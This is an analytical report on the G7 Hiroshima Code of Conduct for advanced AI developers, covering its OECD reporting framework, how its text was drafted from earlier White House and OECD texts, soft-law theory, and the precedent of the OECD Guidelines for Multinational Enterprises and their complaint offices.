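# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for AI developers, its reporting framework and their soft-law precedents

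## What the Hiroshima Code is and what soft law means

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is a voluntary standard for the companies, universities and other bodies that build the most advanced AI systems. The G7 governments published it on 30 October 2023. Its eleven actions range from testing a system for risks before release to helping users recognise AI-generated content, and it sets no penalty for developers that disregard them. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a public website where organisations answer a questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima Code. Lawyers call voluntary standards like this one soft law, and governments had been writing them for decades before the first one for AI.

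### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet once a year. The European Union also takes part, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) includes it in the group. The presidency rotates each year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot make law, so its leaders' agreements take effect only to the extent that someone chooses to act on them.

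The OECD is a larger and more formal body, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, with 38 member countries, including all seven G7 countries. Governments use it to compare policies and agree on standards. Its governing Council can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that adherents, the countries that sign up to it, are expected to do their best to carry out.

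The relevant example is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, on matters such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for governments' own policies. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents. Their obligations are modest. The Council told its Digital Policy Committee to report on how governments implement the Recommendation, no later than five years after its latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The committee, which had proposed the Recommendation, concluded in its 2024 report that adherents were implementing it.

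The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code to build on the OECD AI Principles, but the Code is not an OECD Recommendation. A government that adheres to a Recommendation makes a promise about its own conduct, whereas in the Code governments ask AI developers to act. Almost the only new commitments the G7 made for itself in the Code were to keep the text under review and to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it.

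### Soft law, and why governments choose it

Soft law means written standards that governments or organisations adopt without making them legally binding. Scholars have long argued about the term. The international lawyer Prosper Weil wrote in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all". *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) quotes Weil but takes a milder view, placing soft law on a spectrum between binding treaties and plain political statements. It counts a nonbinding rule as soft law if the rule shapes how states read their binding obligations, and a nonbinding promise if the promise creates expectations about future conduct.

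Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, instead define hard law by three features: it is binding, it is precise, and a third party, such as a court, is responsible for applying it. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these features weakens, so even a binding treaty can be soft if its duties are vague enough. The Hiroshima Code is soft in all three respects. It is not binding, phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of its actions, and no outside body is responsible for deciding whether a developer has complied.

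Nonbinding rules can still change behaviour. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, the 1979 arms-control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States declined to ratify it, but President Reagan announced that the country would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides did so for several years. Each side had a reason to comply even without a court, because cheating would lead the other to stop complying.

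Speed is the reason politicians give most often for choosing soft law. On 31 May 2023, days after the Hiroshima summit, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's senior official for technology, was promoting a voluntary AI code that the EU and the United States would draft together. She told reporters that the EU's AI Act, a binding law then still in the legislature, would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "way too late", according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, argued more generally that a new technology affects people well before legislators work out what to do about it, and that voluntary codes can cover the interval, according to *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*, by the news service Science|Business. The G7 likewise offered its code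 as guidance for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The text was published a little over five months after the summit.

Soft law is also attractive because anyone can adopt a voluntary text, whereas a treaty covers only the states that ratify it. The G7 invited universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse the Hiroshima Code alongside companies. Blinken likewise wanted codes open to all like-minded countries.

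Disagreement between governments was another reason for a voluntary code. In 2023 the EU was finishing a binding law, the AI Act, and Tech Monitor reported that some US officials were unconvinced by the European approach. A voluntary code let both sides endorse the same list of actions without changing their domestic policies. In their December 2023 statement, the ministers acknowledged that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" (G7, 2023). The European Commission presented the Hiroshima Code as an international complement to the AI Act, not a substitute for it.

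Guzman and Meyer offer more theoretical reasons. One is that a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and nobody gains what it loses. Binding rules therefore deter more breaches but increase the combined loss from each one, so states that expect some breaches may rationally prefer soft law. Another is that states that doubt today's rules will suit future circumstances will want rules that are easy to abandon or amend. The second reason fits the Hiroshima Code better, because the G7 called the text a "living document" and gave the pace of the technology as the reason for keeping it under review. The first applies only where states have made promises to one another.

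The usual complaint about soft law is that nothing happens to those who ignore it. Guzman and Meyer accept the premise, arguing that milder consequences for violation weaken the incentive to comply. That incentive is weaker still under the Hiroshima Code, which lacks the reciprocity that held SALT II together. A developer that ignores the code does not release its rivals from their commitments. The 2021 primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* credits soft law with flexibility and speed but warns against letting it replace states' duty to protect rights. In a June 2025 statement reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US civil society organisation that supports the Hiroshima process, called the first company reports a meaningful step towards accountability. It also told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments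 would not supply the legal clarity that human rights require and that they should turn the principles into enforceable law.

A code without penalties can still have legal consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a court can read an organisation's published report on its conduct as evidence of due care. But a company whose lawyers expect a judge to read its report may have some reason to keep it vague.

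### From the Hiroshima summit to the second round of reports

At the summit Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussions that year on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, quotes this instruction from the leaders' communiqué of 20 May. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the leaders welcomed the Hiroshima Code and a set of guiding principles, and called on developers to commit to applying the code.

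On 1 December 2023 the digital ministers included these texts in a larger package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four elements: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the Hiroshima Code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation. The ministers extended the principles to everyone who handles AI, as far as each principle is relevant to them, but kept the code for developers of advanced systems.

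In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the G7 ministers, now under Italy's presidency, took up the code's promise of monitoring. Their working group called on the OECD to develop ways to monitor the code's voluntary application, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with twenty organisations in ten countries, by CAIDP's count. The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and the first round brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

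Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified the questionnaire for small and medium-sized firms, and it now distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications on them or only deploy them. In 2023 the G7 had addressed a narrower group, developers of "the most advanced AI systems". The OECD received 31 reports on the new version between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and the second round of reports has been public since October. Organisations can submit reports all year, and the OECD will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

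### The Friends Group

Countries outside the G7 can show support by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group that Japan launched in May 2024 alongside the OECD's ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported that it began with more than 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 it had 66, and a Partners' Community of 38 companies, international bodies and other organisations had formed alongside it. A country that joins expresses support for the spirit of the process but takes on no duty to make its companies report.

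The group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026 and announced a plan for the year, published with a list of who leads each activity (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Half of the plan concerns governance. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to run workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework, and Singapore and Japan are to map the Hiroshima Code to the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most capable systems. The other half concerns the use of AI and includes shared case studies, as well as training courses that the World Bank and Japan organise.

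All of this is voluntary, and the entries vary considerably in ambition. Several of the companies mostly list work they already do. The entry for Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, consists of its transparency website, its economic index, its own safety policy and the fact that it reports under the framework. Only four of the 66 members (Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore) have ministries or regulators listed as project leaders, and the plan contains no target for the number of organisations that report. The plan will probably make the Hiroshima Code better known, but it seems less likely to put pressure on a developer that prefers not to take part.

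### The parts of a soft-law system

Soft-law systems differ in the procedures that support the written standard. Some have a complaints body, where outsiders can bring a case against a company. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises (MNE Guidelines), a code of responsible business conduct, work this way. OECD Watch's *OECD Guidelines* describes them as nonbinding for companies but binding on the governments that sign them, which must provide the complaint offices. Other systems rely on peer review, in which governments examine one another's performance against an agreed standard and publish recommendations. In self-reporting, an organisation gives its own account of its conduct. Verification means that someone else checks whether that account is true.

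Finally, a standard may become law when legislators turn its contents into binding rules. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) is a well-known case. By 2021 every adherent that answered an OECD survey had privacy legislation, though such a survey cannot show how many would have legislated without the Recommendation.

The Hiroshima arrangement has a written standard and self-reporting, but no complaints body, peer review, outside verification or built-in way for the standard to become law.

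The history of older OECD standards can partly answer whether the Hiroshima arrangement is enough to change what companies do. Some of these standards have been running for more than forty years, several with the parts that the Hiroshima arrangement lacks, so one can examine what such systems have achieved and which parts were responsible.

The rest depends on the reports, which the OECD (2026) presents as comparable information that fosters trust and accountability. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of what the world's 100 largest companies disclose about their handling of AI risks, even version 2.0 has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could submit a report without naming any risk. The second question is whether AI developers have nonetheless reported anything meaningful.

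## How the text of the Hiroshima Code was put together

Much of the wording of the Hiroshima Code had already appeared elsewhere when the G7 published it in October 2023. The largest share closely matches the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House that July. Other phrases match the OECD AI Principles, earlier G7 statements and the EU's draft AI Act. The G7 has published no drafting history, so most of these links are inferred from comparing the texts, and only a few are documented.

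### The eleven actions and their predecessors

The Code opens with a preamble of general statements, followed by eleven numbered actions. Each action has a one-sentence heading and then some detail, which is more than a page long for action 1 and a few lines long for action 11.

The Code's headings took shape in three steps. In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight commitments for companies developing generative models. On 7 September, after an online meeting, the G7's digital ministers issued a statement listing ten principles that a future text "could include" (G7, 2023). The Code followed seven weeks later with eleven actions.

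| Action in the Code (G7, October) | Draft principle (G7, September) | Company commitment (White House, July) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test systems and reduce their risks throughout development and use | Safety measures before release | Internal and external testing |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Vulnerabilities after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 3. Publicly report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
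| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing | Information sharing |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Risk management plans and policies | None |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Security controls | Security for unreleased models |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | Watermarking or similar techniques | Watermarking or similar, for audio and images |
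| 8. Prioritise research on risks | Research on risks | Research on societal risks |
| 9. Prioritise AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Nearly identical | AI for society's greatest challenges |
| 10. Support international technical standards | Technical standards | None |
| 11. Protect data quality, personal data and intellectual property | None | None |

All eight company commitments have counterparts in the Code. Action 11 is the only action missing from both earlier lists, but the ministers had signalled it in September, when they said they would keep considering copyright and data protection as part of the principles.

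### Action 1: testing for dangerous capabilities

Under action 1, developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for the testers to consider. The first five are in the White House text, in the same order.

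| Risk | White House, July 2023 | Change in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop | Adds nuclear risks and a mention of non-state actors |
| Cyber | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Adds the word "offensive" |
| Tool use | Effects of connecting a system to tools, including control of physical systems | Adds health and safety, and interference with critical infrastructure |
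| Self-replication | Models making copies of themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, including privacy law |
| Democracy and human rights | None | New entry, which covers disinformation |
| Chain reactions | None | New entry, for events that could affect up to an entire city |

The two cyber entries share 27 consecutive words, including the remark that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Two groups of officials are very unlikely to have written that independently. In the weapons entry, the G7 version omits a comma from the American list, so "design, acquisition" becomes "design acquisition".

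The list is not in the September draft, where the corresponding principle is a single line about safety measures and societal risks. The Code therefore almost certainly draws on the July text, either directly or through a draft that someone else had based on it.

They also softened the sentence that introduces the list. Companies promise to give these risks "significant attention" under the White House text, while organisations following the Code "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate". The Code is broader in other respects. The White House commitment applied only to major public releases of models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, whereas action 1 applies at every stage of an advanced system's life and calls for developers to document their tests.

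The passages around the list come from other sources. Under the Code, testing should seek to keep systems safe "throughout their entire lifecycle so that they do not pose unreasonable risks". The OECD AI Principles of 2019 contain nearly the same sentence, under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle and pose no unreasonable safety risk. The G7 also asks developers to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, in wording that closely follows an OECD sentence. Neither passage is in the White House commitments.

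Some of the Code's vocabulary, such as "placement on the market" and "technical documentation", is standard in EU product law, and the AI Act uses both concepts. Action 1 also uses the term "systemic risk", and the Act has a category for models with such risk. The EU was still negotiating the Act in October 2023, so either text could have influenced the other on this point. The entry on chain reactions has no counterpart in the White House text, the September draft or the OECD AI Principles.

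### Action 3: public transparency reports

Action 3 matters most for the later reporting framework because it covers public disclosure. Three versions of its heading survive. In July, companies promised to report publicly on "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". In September the ministers kept this phrase and added "ensuring sufficient transparency". By October the addition had become "to support ensuring sufficient transparency, thereby contributing to increase accountability". The final wording reads like a compromise between officials who wanted a guarantee of transparency and others who did not, although no published document confirms this.

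The detail below the heading follows the White House text just as closely. Both texts call for a report on every significant new release and list the same contents in the same order: safety evaluations, the system's limitations, its effects on society, and red-teaming results. Both also use the phrase "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use".

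The G7 changed the commitment on public reports that the companies had made in July. It asked developers to cover risks to human rights and privacy as well, and to keep the reports up to date. It left out the reference to dangerous capabilities, which the companies had promised to evaluate and report on as far as they responsibly could. The companies had also committed to reports that "should include" all four items. The G7 put "for example" before the list of contents, so a developer can leave out any one item and still maintain that it has followed action 3 of the Code.

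The requirement that transparency reports be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately appears to come from the EU. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included almost exactly this requirement for high-risk systems, in an article on transparency. The G7 text also says transparency reports should contain "meaningful information", which the OECD AI Principles ask for about AI systems, but the phrase is so common that the match proves little.

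### Which links are documented

The G7 acknowledges only one source, the OECD AI Principles. The five that apply to developers concern inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Each is an aim with a sentence or two of explanation, and none covers red-teaming, watermarks or the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The Code's general outlook and several of its sentences come from the OECD, but its practical guidance for developers comes mostly from White House material.

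The documents show contact between the White House commitments and the Hiroshima process, but they don't show that the Code's drafters adopted text from the commitments. In the July document, the US government said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published in September, lists twenty governments that American officials consulted while developing the commitments, including all six of the other G7 countries. It also describes the commitments as complementing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. Because that process had begun in May, other G7 governments may have influenced the July text as well as borrowed from it.

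Two outside accounts support an American origin. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, published by the US AI company Inflection on the day the Code appeared, describes the Code as building on existing commitments "like those made at the White House in July". This is the reading of a company that had signed those commitments, and Inflection does not say that it took part in drafting the Code. *Generative AI*, a report by Malgieri and Kamath (2023) for the Brussels think tank CERRE, mentions in passing that the G7 developed the guiding principles and the Code "based on EU and US drafts". CERRE had sent recommendations to the European Commission during its consultation on the G7 texts, so Malgieri and Kamath were close to the process, but they were not negotiators and do not say which passages came from which side.

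Their remark may also explain what became of the voluntary code that the EU and the United States planned together in May 2023. The two governments never issued a joint code under their own names, so there is no finished text to compare with the G7's. Officials may have taken their drafts to the G7 instead. This is a guess, but it would fit the dates and the mixture of American and European phrases.

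The influence of the OECD's survey of G7 governments is better documented, though more for the choice of topics than for the wording. The OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI in mid-2023. The resulting report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), "helped inform and structure discussions" in the Hiroshima process, according to its abstract. The ministers' September statement lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as the main concerns the report identified. Canada's privacy commissioner told members of parliament on 25 October 2023 that disinformation had worried the G7 ministers most and that privacy came third, according to openparliament.ca (2023), a website that publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings. In similar testimony on the same site, the commissioner also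 mentioned copyright and bias.

These concerns closely match what the G7 added to the American material. The White House commitments do not mention disinformation, and their references to intellectual property concern only the companies' own. The Code covers disinformation in actions 1 and 8, and respect for other people's copyright in action 11. The OECD report probably contributed to these additions, but governments that already worried about copyright would presumably have raised it in the negotiations even without the questionnaire.

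Because so much of the text was American in origin, the most prominent US developers had already accepted most of actions 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 and could easily endorse the Code. The governments got a text quickly and could expect the main companies to support it, but they asked those companies for relatively little that was new, chiefly published risk management policies, work on technical standards, and measures on data and copyright.

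### The sentence about the MNE Guidelines

The Code refers to the MNE Guidelines once, in the preamble. It states there that governments "must abide by" their obligations under human rights law, while private-sector activities "should be in line with" international frameworks such as the MNE Guidelines and the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Guiding Principles are a 2011 standard on states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed.

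AGORA's copy of the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which the G7 published alongside the Code, contains the same sentence with one small difference in its first half. The sentence is not in the White House commitments or the September draft. Its reference to the United Nations standard has a precedent within the G7. The digital ministers' declaration of 30 April, issued before the Hiroshima summit, urged technology companies to behave responsibly and reaffirmed the ministers' support for the UN Guiding Principles (G7, 2023). That passage does not mention the MNE Guidelines. The declaration was also a source for other parts of the preamble, which repeats its phrase "harnessing the opportunities of innovation" next to a similar list of values.

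The sentence shows that the G7 governments knew of the MNE Guidelines and regarded them as applicable to AI developers, but not that anyone used them as a model for the eleven actions. The Code never uses the term "due diligence", which is central to the MNE Guidelines, and it has no procedure for complaints. Under Action 5, organisations are asked to "identify, assess, prevent, and address risks". That wording could equally reflect due diligence or an ordinary risk management framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which the White House text cites by name.

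The sentence also creates no new obligation, because governments that adhere to the MNE Guidelines already expect multinational companies, including those that develop AI, to follow them.

### "Should", "commit" and "are encouraged"

The most common verb in the Code is "should". In four places, however, organisations "commit" to something, twice in action 1 and twice in action 8. Action 1 even contains the phrase "organizations making these commitments". This is odd in a text that governments wrote and that no company had signed when it appeared. The word made sense in the White House document, because companies were making commitments in it. The drafters probably copied the American text and did not change all the verbs.

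Elsewhere the drafters changed the companies' wording, usually to something weaker. In July the companies committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws, or to add AI to their existing reward programmes. Action 2 uses the same phrase, but organisations "are encouraged to consider" such schemes as one example of how to get flaws reported. The companies had also agreed to develop tools for checking whether their systems had generated a given image or recording. Under action 7, developers "should also endeavor" to do so.

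The phrase "are encouraged" occurs eight times in the eleven actions. The Code uses it for all of the detail in action 10, on technical standards, and most of the detail in action 11, on data and copyright. Neither action has a counterpart among the company commitments, so the G7 used its weakest verb for much of what it was asking signatories to do for the first time.

Action 11 is also weaker than the matching guiding principle. In AGORA's copy of the principles, appropriate transparency of training datasets "should also be supported", whereas in the Code "appropriate measures could include transparency", among other options. A developer that discloses nothing about its training data therefore departs from the principle but, read literally, not from the Code. The G7 published both texts on the same day, and the Code was supposed to be the more detailed one.

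The governments' own promise about monitoring is similarly cautious. They commit only to "develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD and others, for monitoring tools "to help organizations stay accountable". In the next sentence they encourage organisations to contribute to monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". They do not say that anyone would check on the organisations. The promise is not in the White House text or the September statement, so it entered the process late, and no published source shows which government wanted it. The reporting framework exists because the G7 returned to this promise in 2024, and its reliance on what organisations say about themselves is consistent with the 2023 wording.

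### National rules, and the missing means of redress

A loosely worded code could still be useful if it described what the G7 countries already require at home. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars at Japanese universities, tested this in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* by comparing the code's eleven actions with one main document from each of five jurisdictions. The documents were Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, the EU's AI Act, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a British government paper on safety practices for the most advanced AI, and the White House commitments. France, Germany and Italy come under the EU.

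Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a high degree of overlap. Only four of the 55 pairings of an action with a jurisdiction have no match. Canada's code has no counterpart to action 8 (research) or action 9 (global challenges), the British paper has none to action 9, and the White House commitments have none to action 11. The two conclude that the Code can serve as a common reference point for countries with very different systems, and that governments could cite it or incorporate parts of it in new rules.

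The documents do overlap, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. The White House commitments were a source for the Code, and Japan built the G7's principles into its own guidelines, so both were bound to match. Some of the other matches are loose. For action 9, the counterparts in the AI Act include its general purpose of protecting the environment and its conditions for regulatory test schemes, neither of which requires a developer to work on climate change. Most importantly, the comparison records whether a document covers a topic, not how much it demands. The EU can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, while the other four documents are voluntary.

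Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that the text's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to agree on definitions, including a criterion for which systems count as advanced, and to add standard formats for transparency reports and incident reports. They also propose certification for high-risk systems and regular audits. They wrote in 2024, before the OECD opened its questionnaire, which has since partly met their request for a standard format.

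There is a reasonable case for leaving the text loose. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 avoided a rigid definition of advanced AI so that the Code could adapt as the technology changed. More exact wording can become outdated, as it did in the White House commitments, whose scope depended on a comparison with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those models were at the frontier in July 2023 and are now long out of date. G7 members also had different domestic policies, which had already favoured a voluntary code. In September 2023 their ministers left members free to implement the principles through law, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two, and a detailed text would have been harder for all of them to accept.

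Both arguments are stronger for definitions and testing methods than for another of the proposals, a means of redress for people whom AI systems harm. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 encourage developers and deployers to offer users and injured parties a way to settle disputes. They also suggest that governments discuss fast, cheap procedures for such claims and consider shifting the burden of proof, so that an injured person would not have to show how an AI system caused the damage. Shifting the burden of proof would require changes to national law, and G7 countries could easily disagree about it. But a company can set up a complaints procedure without new laws or agreement among governments, and the procedure would not become obsolete with the next generation of models.

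The OECD AI Principles state that people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its outcome, and the UN Guiding Principles treat access to remedy as one of their three main subjects. The G7 cited both documents but included neither provision in the eleven actions. Action 2 comes closest, since it says outsiders should have ways to report vulnerabilities. Such a report may get a system repaired, but it does not provide a remedy to anyone the system has harmed. People with a grievance against an AI developer have to look outside the Code, for instance to the complaint offices that governments run under the MNE Guidelines.

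## The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and their complaint offices

The MNE Guidelines have eleven chapters, on subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and tax. Companies follow them voluntarily, but each of the 52 governments that have adhered to them must run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. The present complaint procedure dates from 2000, so researchers can use a quarter of a century of results to judge what a complaints body can add to a voluntary code.

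### The rival UN code

In the early 1970s, developing countries pushed for a legally binding international code of conduct for transnational corporations operating on their territory. They did so through the Group of 77, their coalition at the United Nations. *Fifty years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026), by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, describes this as direct pressure on the OECD's members, which were the main home countries of such companies. Those governments had agreed in 1961 to open their economies to one another's investment, but they had no matching rules on how the investors should behave. Trade unions in the rich countries also objected to that gap. They feared that companies operating in many countries would be harder to bargain with and would create fewer jobs at home.

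The OECD governments adopted the MNE Guidelines on 21 June 1976, as part of a declaration on international investment. The UN negotiations on a code began only in the late 1970s, according to *United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, a summary from Columbia University's centre on investment, so the rich countries already had a voluntary text of their own when the talks opened. These dates fit TUAC's account of the wider rivalry, though TUAC has an interest in stressing the unions' role. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, records that the talks failed in 1993, when governments were loosening their rules on foreign investment in the hope of faster development. That shift could have ended the talks even without a competing text, so it is hard to say how much the OECD Guidelines contributed.

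The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code in somewhat similar circumstances, while the EU was negotiating a binding AI Act. The similarity is limited, because the EU took part in both efforts and passed the Act.

### What the revisions of 2000, 2011 and 2023 added

The original Guidelines did not provide for complaint offices. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) dates the requirement to set up National Contact Points (NCPs) to 1979, while the OECD dates it to 1984. They also disagree on whether the early NCPs were supposed to receive complaints or only to promote the Guidelines. In the 2000 revision, governments gave NCPs a procedure for handling complaints. A civil society group filed its first complaint in May 2001, about a copper mine in Zambia.

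In 2011, governments added a chapter on human rights to the Guidelines, in line with the UN Guiding Principles, and called on companies to check their supply chains for harm, as OECD Watch's *Submission to OECD WPRBC Stocktaking on the OECD Guidelines* (2021) recounts. OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society organisations that follows the complaints closely, was disappointed at the time. It complained in its statement on the 2011 text that governments had given NCPs no power to investigate or impose sanctions.

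The 2023 revision matters most for AI. According to OECD Watch's *Updated OECD Guidelines give civil society more grounds to demand corporate accountability*, governments wrote a six-step due diligence process into the text and made clear that it covers the use of a company's products, including by individuals, as well as its supply chain. Much of the harm that people fear from AI would occur when somebody other than the developer uses the system, and under the older wording a developer could more easily have treated such harm as the user's responsibility. Governments also asked companies to carry out due diligence on the effects of new technology. They agreed that NCPs should follow up on finished cases and must undergo reviews by other governments.

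### Due diligence in six steps

Due diligence, in this sense, is a continuing effort by a company to find the harm it does or might do, to deal with it and to account for the result. The harm in question is harm to people, society or the environment, so a dangerous product counts even if it makes money. The process has six steps:

1. Adopt policies on responsible conduct and build them into the company's management.
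2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm connected with the company's operations, products and services.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether these measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done about the harm.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

Companies repeat these steps and carry out several at once. What they should do depends on how they are involved in the harm. A factory owner who makes staff work in an unsafe building causes harm. A clothing brand contributes to harm if it places orders so urgent that a supplier can meet them only through forced overtime. A bank that lends to the supplier may be linked to the harm only through that business relationship, in which case it should mainly use what influence it has.

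A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe and then work through the rest. Over two-thirds of the biggest listed companies worldwide have pledged to run their business responsibly, but the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026) found that their practice lags behind.

### How a complaint proceeds

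Anyone with an interest in the matter may file a complaint, officially called a "specific instance", from any country and at no charge. The company must operate in or from an adherent country, but the harm can occur elsewhere. The 2025 complaints concerned events in 56 countries, 24 of which do not adhere to the MNE Guidelines, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). When more than one NCP could take a case, the offices agree on which will lead, usually the one in the company's home country.

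Filing is free, but pursuing a complaint can be expensive. *Remedy Remains Rare* (Daniel, Wilde-Ramsing et al., 2015), a study for OECD Watch, found that NCPs often left complainants to pay for translation and travel. When Thai and Filipino factory unions complained about the clothing company Triumph International, the Swiss NCP would hold meetings only in Switzerland and offered no money for the journey. Complainants also risk retaliation. An Indian supplier of the clothing brand G-Star responded to a complaint by bringing a criminal defamation case against the Dutch organisations supporting the complaint.

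The NCP next makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint is genuine and the issue is "material and substantiated", without yet deciding whether the company did anything wrong. The rules don't define "substantiated", and NCPs have applied very different tests. In 2013, Bahraini and international groups filed complaints against Gamma in Britain and Trovicor in Germany, alleging that Bahrain's government had used the companies' surveillance equipment against activists. Neither company would confirm this, and the complainants had no direct proof of a sale. The British NCP nonetheless accepted the complaint against Gamma and later found that the company had breached the MNE Guidelines. Daniel and colleagues cite the two cases as an example of NCPs applying different standards.

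The Mexican NCP was much stricter with landowners who complained about a mine run by Excellon Resources. The landowners submitted university tests showing arsenic in the mine's waste water at five times the level acceptable for human consumption. The NCP rejected the tests as inconclusive, out of date and unofficial. Daniel and colleagues argue that this amounts to asking for proof when a credible allegation should be enough at that stage. Their argument is persuasive, since a complainant who already had an official ruling would have less need of an NCP.

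If the NCP accepts a complaint, it offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation. Neither side has to take part. The NCP then publishes a final statement, which may report an agreement or recommend that the company make changes. Some NCPs also issue a determination, a formal finding on whether the company observed the MNE Guidelines. Only seven of the 52 NCPs have done so in cases closed over the last three years. No NCP can fine a company or order it to pay compensation.

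The last stage is follow-up, when the NCP checks whether the company has kept an agreement or acted on the recommendations. Everything up to the final statement should take 12 to 14 months.

### The complaint against Uber

A complaint about the ride-hailing company Uber dealt with the management of workers by algorithm, a subject close to AI. On 6 April 2021, the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber's operations worldwide. It alleged that Uber had not carried out adequate due diligence on drivers' health and safety, their pay and hours, or its practice of deactivating drivers (shutting them out of the app). It also alleged that Uber had not properly monitored how the COVID-19 pandemic affected drivers.

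The NCP accepted the complaint and offered mediation, but mediation never began because the two sides could not agree on the terms of reference. The NCP then examined the issues itself and published its final statement on 21 May 2025, with three findings against Uber. It found that Uber had not met its due diligence responsibilities on pay, despite a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. It also found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and drivers' means of contesting a decision, and it noted both the risks of algorithmic decisions and the allegations of racial bias. Finally, it found that Uber had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions affecting them.

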